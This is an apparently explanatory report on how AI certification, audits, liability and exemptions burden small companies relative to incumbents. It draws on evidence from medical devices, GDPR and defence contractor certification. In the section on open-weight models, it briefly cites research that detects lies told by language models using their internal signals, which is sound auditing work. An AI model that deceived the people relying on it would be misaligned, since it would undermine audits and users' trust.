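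A standard can unintentionally favour incumbents if the committee writes down the procedures its members already follow. Those members then comply at almost no cost, while everyone else has to reorganise. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recommends standards that set a goal and let each company choose how to reach it, along with subsidies for small companies and free early access to drafts. Free access alone would save a company little, since all 35 or so planned standards would cost €3,500 to €10,500 at typical prices of €100 to €300 each.

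California's SB 813 could also have given large developers influence over the certifier. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the 2025 version allowed industry consortia to become certifiers if they were financially independent. A consortium could have met that condition and still drawn its experts from competitors of the companies it was evaluating.

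Size also helps with indemnities, since a startup's promise to cover its customers' losses is worth no more than its assets.

Examination costs make insurance relatively cheaper for companies that buy large policies. If an insurer spends $20,000 examining each applicant, that adds 2% to a $1 million premium and doubles a $20,000 one. The very largest developers benefit less than this suggests because they cannot buy enough cover at any price. The companies that gain most are probably large businesses that use AI or sell ordinary AI products.

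Certificates could also tie small companies to their suppliers. If a startup has certified an agent built on one developer's model, it may have to repeat the tests before switching to another developer's. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this kind of switching cost and finds that it weakens the pressure on a vendor to fix problems, because customers who notice them cannot easily leave.

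### Medical devices under lighter rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides the closest evidence on approval and entry. It examines what happened when the FDA moved certain types of medical device into a less regulated class. Devices in Class III, the riskiest, generally need premarket approval. Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, and most Class I devices need little more than factory registration. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, premarket approval cost $75 million on average. Clearance cost $24 million and delayed the product by ten months.

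Rogers compared each type of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move, before and after the change. The FDA moved twelve types, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group from Class II to Class I.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| New companies | Up 600% | Up 72% |
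| Established companies expanding into the device type | Fivefold increase | No clear change |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the device | No clear change | Down 61% to 71% |

The 600% increase began from a very low base. Before the change, a new company entered each device type about once every ten years, and afterwards about once every 17 months. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier draft, Matthew Fiedler noted that only about 30% of the additional devices came from new entrants, so established companies also responded strongly.

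Rogers found that after the move out of Class III, companies with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. Company size was unrelated to experience in the data, so knowing how to get through an approval process seems to be an advantage separate from size. An AI company that had already certified three products would probably have the same advantage.

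The study is weaker evidence about how large an effect to expect from AI certificates, because a $24 million clearance is a far higher barrier than an audit that costs a few hundred thousand. The FDA also chose devices that it already considered relatively safe. Rogers estimates that lighter rules stop raising the share of reported incidents that are serious only once a type of device has been on the market for about 30 years, for moves out of Class III, or about 63 years, for moves out of Class II. No generative AI product is nearly that old. The results support the claim that high approval costs keep new companies out, but they do not show that AI regulators could drop the approval without harm.

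### Data protection and market concentration

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, created new legal and technical work for every business that handled personal data, though it did not require certification. Some of that work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The number of new apps that went on to succeed also fell by more than 40%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, though many of the missing apps might have found few users anyway.

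*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, more than 27,000 leading websites cut their use of these vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

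A law can hurt small firms and help large ones without costing companies much on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that the GDPR raised companies' production costs by 0.1% to 0.6%. It describes the size of this increase as less certain than the finding that the burden fell on small firms and benefited large ones.

The vendor results could support certification as easily as they count against it. A website that shares visitors' data with a vendor can get into trouble if the vendor breaks the rules. It has no cheap way to check an unfamiliar vendor, so it may keep Google and drop the others. A certificate that websites trusted would have given small vendors a way to reassure them.

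### Security certificates for defence contractors

The US defence programme is a better guide to what happens when a private certificate becomes compulsory. Its rules depend on the information a contractor handles and make no exception for small companies:

| Level | Who checks | Estimated cost to a small contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor itself | $5,977 a year |
| 2, less sensitive contracts | The contractor itself | $37,196 over three years |
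| 2, more sensitive contracts | An accredited private assessor | $104,670 over three years |
| 3 | The government, after a Level 2 certificate | An extra $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year |

A larger company pays $117,768 for the Level 2 certificate, according to Petronella Tech, which sells compliance services. The assessor's fee is higher for a larger company, $52,056 against $31,234, because the work takes more people and hours. But the department expects small contractors to hire outside specialists to prepare, while larger ones use their own security staff, so the larger company's total cost is only 13% higher. The certificate costs a contractor with $1 million in sales about 3.5% of its revenue each year, and one with $100 million about 0.04%.

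Actual spending has often been higher. Secureframe, another compliance vendor, cites a survey in which 45% of contractors with the certificate had spent between $101,000 and $250,000, and 15% had spent more than $500,000. The official estimate leaves out the cost of the security measures themselves, because contractors have been required to have them in place since the end of 2017. A small company that ignored the earlier rule now has to pay for both the measures and the certification.

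Small contractors told the department that these costs would drive many of them out of the defence market, and that a shortage of assessors would push up prices. The department declined to relax the rules for small companies, replying that sensitive information is just as valuable when a small company holds it, and that a business that cannot protect the information should not receive it.

Nobody yet knows how many will leave. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* reports estimates that the requirement will affect 1,104 small companies in its first year and 229,818 by the fourth.

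### How a certificate can help a newcomer

Buyers already trust a well-known company to some extent, while a startup has to persuade each of them separately. If 40 potential customers each send a startup their own security questionnaire, and each takes $5,000 of staff time to answer, a certificate that they all accept instead saves the startup money at any price below $200,000 and lets it sell sooner. Rogers cites research by Daniel Carpenter and others who argue that strict approval can increase entry in this way, because customers buy more readily from an unfamiliar company if a regulator has checked its product.

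Some European customers seem to be asking for such proof. A contributor to TechRound's *Experts Comment* said that in 2026 large companies were making AI Act documents a condition of their contracts, and that founders who prepared them early could use them to win business. Investors do not yet seem to mark down startups that face more of this work. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, which sorted German AI startups by how the AI Act would treat them, found that compliance costs did not yet show in their funding. But the heaviest duties had not begun to apply, so the costs may have been too far off for investors to take into account.

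### Does liability drive small companies out?

Even an expensive certificate could help small companies if it came with legal protection and lawsuits threatened them more than the certificate's cost did. Light aircraft are the usual example. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 a year in the early 1990s. They blamed the decline on lawsuits, including some over planes that were decades old, and in 1986 Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes. In 1994 Congress barred most injury suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production.

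Lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since demand was weak and buyers could choose from many used planes. The example also provides little evidence about newcomers. Cessna was one of the biggest manufacturers, with thousands of old planes still flying, while a new company had no old planes to be sued over. Congress also did not ask for a new certificate in return, because aircraft designs already needed federal approval.

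Rogers's evidence on medical devices tests more directly whether fear of lawsuits is the main barrier to new companies. Lawsuits cost American device makers up to 3.8% of revenue by one estimate, and Rogers cites research that this threatens smaller firms. According to Rogers, companies could no longer cite FDA clearance as a legal defence once the agency moved their devices from Class II to Class I. Yet 72% more new companies entered after the move, so cheaper approval evidently mattered more to them than the lost defence.

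Lawsuits bankrupted some of the newcomers. The share of injury claims against small device makers that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply after the change, and the improvement in safety came mainly from larger companies, which had more to lose in court, an example of the judgment-proof problem. Rogers attributes the safer devices to the lost defence, and notes that a later group of devices, which had no such defence to lose, did not become safer. The explanation is plausible but not certain, since the Supreme Court had already allowed design claims over 510(k) devices in *Lohr* in 1996.

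Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would check on them. For an AI startup, the premiums and audits could bring back much of the cost of certification.

### Exempting small developers

Lawmakers can avoid much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to hire an IVO only if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. If the IVO charged $5 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the smallest covered developer's average yearly revenue. Illinois also exempts small developers from its yearly audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the same approach for data protection in India, where the law can reserve the heaviest duties for the largest processors.

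The bill's yearly outside audit also applies to smaller developers, those that over three years have $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. If the audit cost $2 million, a developer at those minimums would spend about 12% of its yearly revenue on it, but that would equal only 0.6% of its yearly AI spending. A company that can raise $1 billion to build models can pay for an audit, so revenue alone is a misleading measure of the burden on AI startups.

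An exemption based on size removes the outside check on small companies, which lawsuits deter least because they have the least to lose. A developer that trained a model above the bill's computing threshold but had spent only $900 million on AI would need neither an auditor nor an IVO, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger rival's.

Lawmakers could require every company to be certified and make large companies pay for small ones, but this gets expensive quickly. If one company with $1 billion in revenue and ten with $10 million each needed a $2 million certificate, a levy would have to take 2% of every company's revenue, including $20 million from the large one. Cheaper tests for less dangerous products would help more. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that software will have to do much of the checking, partly because human experts cannot keep up with systems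 that change so often. Automated checks would also reduce the fixed cost for small companies, if they could get the software cheaply.

### Private requirements on exempt companies

A company that the law exempts may still need a certificate to find customers or insurance. Under the defence programme, a main contractor must pass the certification requirement on to every subcontractor that will handle the protected information, so a ten-person machine shop that has never dealt directly with the government may need a certificate.

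Private standards can spread in a similar way without a law. *Position* (2026), a paper on tracking the energy use of open-source AI, considers the objection that voluntary standards become compulsory in practice once funders, conferences or platforms adopt them. The same could happen with the combined AIUC-1 and SOC 2 review. If insurers start using the AI exclusions they have filed, a small company might also need an audit to buy back its cover.

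The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would not stop a hospital from demanding the same certificate from a startup with 12 employees as from Microsoft. The startup would have more room to negotiate than it has with a regulator, since it could look for another customer or insurer, and insurers that compete for business tend to relax their conditions. For now, the evidence that private requirements are reaching small AI companies comes mostly from vendors and commentators, and there are no good figures on how many have lost a contract because they lacked a certificate.

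### Open-weight models

Certification is least suited to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download, run and change the model.

A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from each copy to cover the cost of a certificate. Large companies can pay for it from their other businesses, and several of the best-known open-weight models come from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. An exemption for all open-weight models would therefore help some of the biggest incumbents, while a requirement without exemptions would burden universities and small laboratories most.

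A certificate describes the model the certifier tested. If a user retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, the certificate is no longer a reliable description of it. Certifying the finished products would make more sense, but if 500 startups built on the same model, they might pay for many of the same tests 500 times. With a shared public evaluation of the original model, each startup would only have to test what it had changed.

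Open weights have one advantage for auditors, who can examine the model without asking permission. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how an audit's success depends on access to a model's internal workings, the number of questions the auditor can ask, and computing power. One of their three tasks was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. They trained small detectors, with no more than 30,000 parameters, on the models' outputs and internal signals. The first layer of internal access helped greatly, and deeper access added little. With a closed model, the developer decides whether an auditor gets even that first layer. An open-weight developer with little money could therefore get useful checks from outsiders, although no one would be obliged to do them.

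The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for open weights. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new public report, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The emergency power to suspend a model would work poorly for open weights, because a suspension order cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The bill could also reach small companies that adapt somebody else's model. The reporting duty applies to any developer above the bill's computing threshold, whatever its revenue, and the U.S. House of Representatives' text counts computing from both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If a startup downloads an open-weight model above that threshold and spends $5,000 fine-tuning it for dentists, the bill could be read to make the startup a frontier developer, which must publish a report on the model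 or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. It could also be read to treat only the original developer as having trained the model. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for which changes to a model are substantial, which could settle the question. Until then, a careful startup would have a reason to rent a large company's closed model instead.
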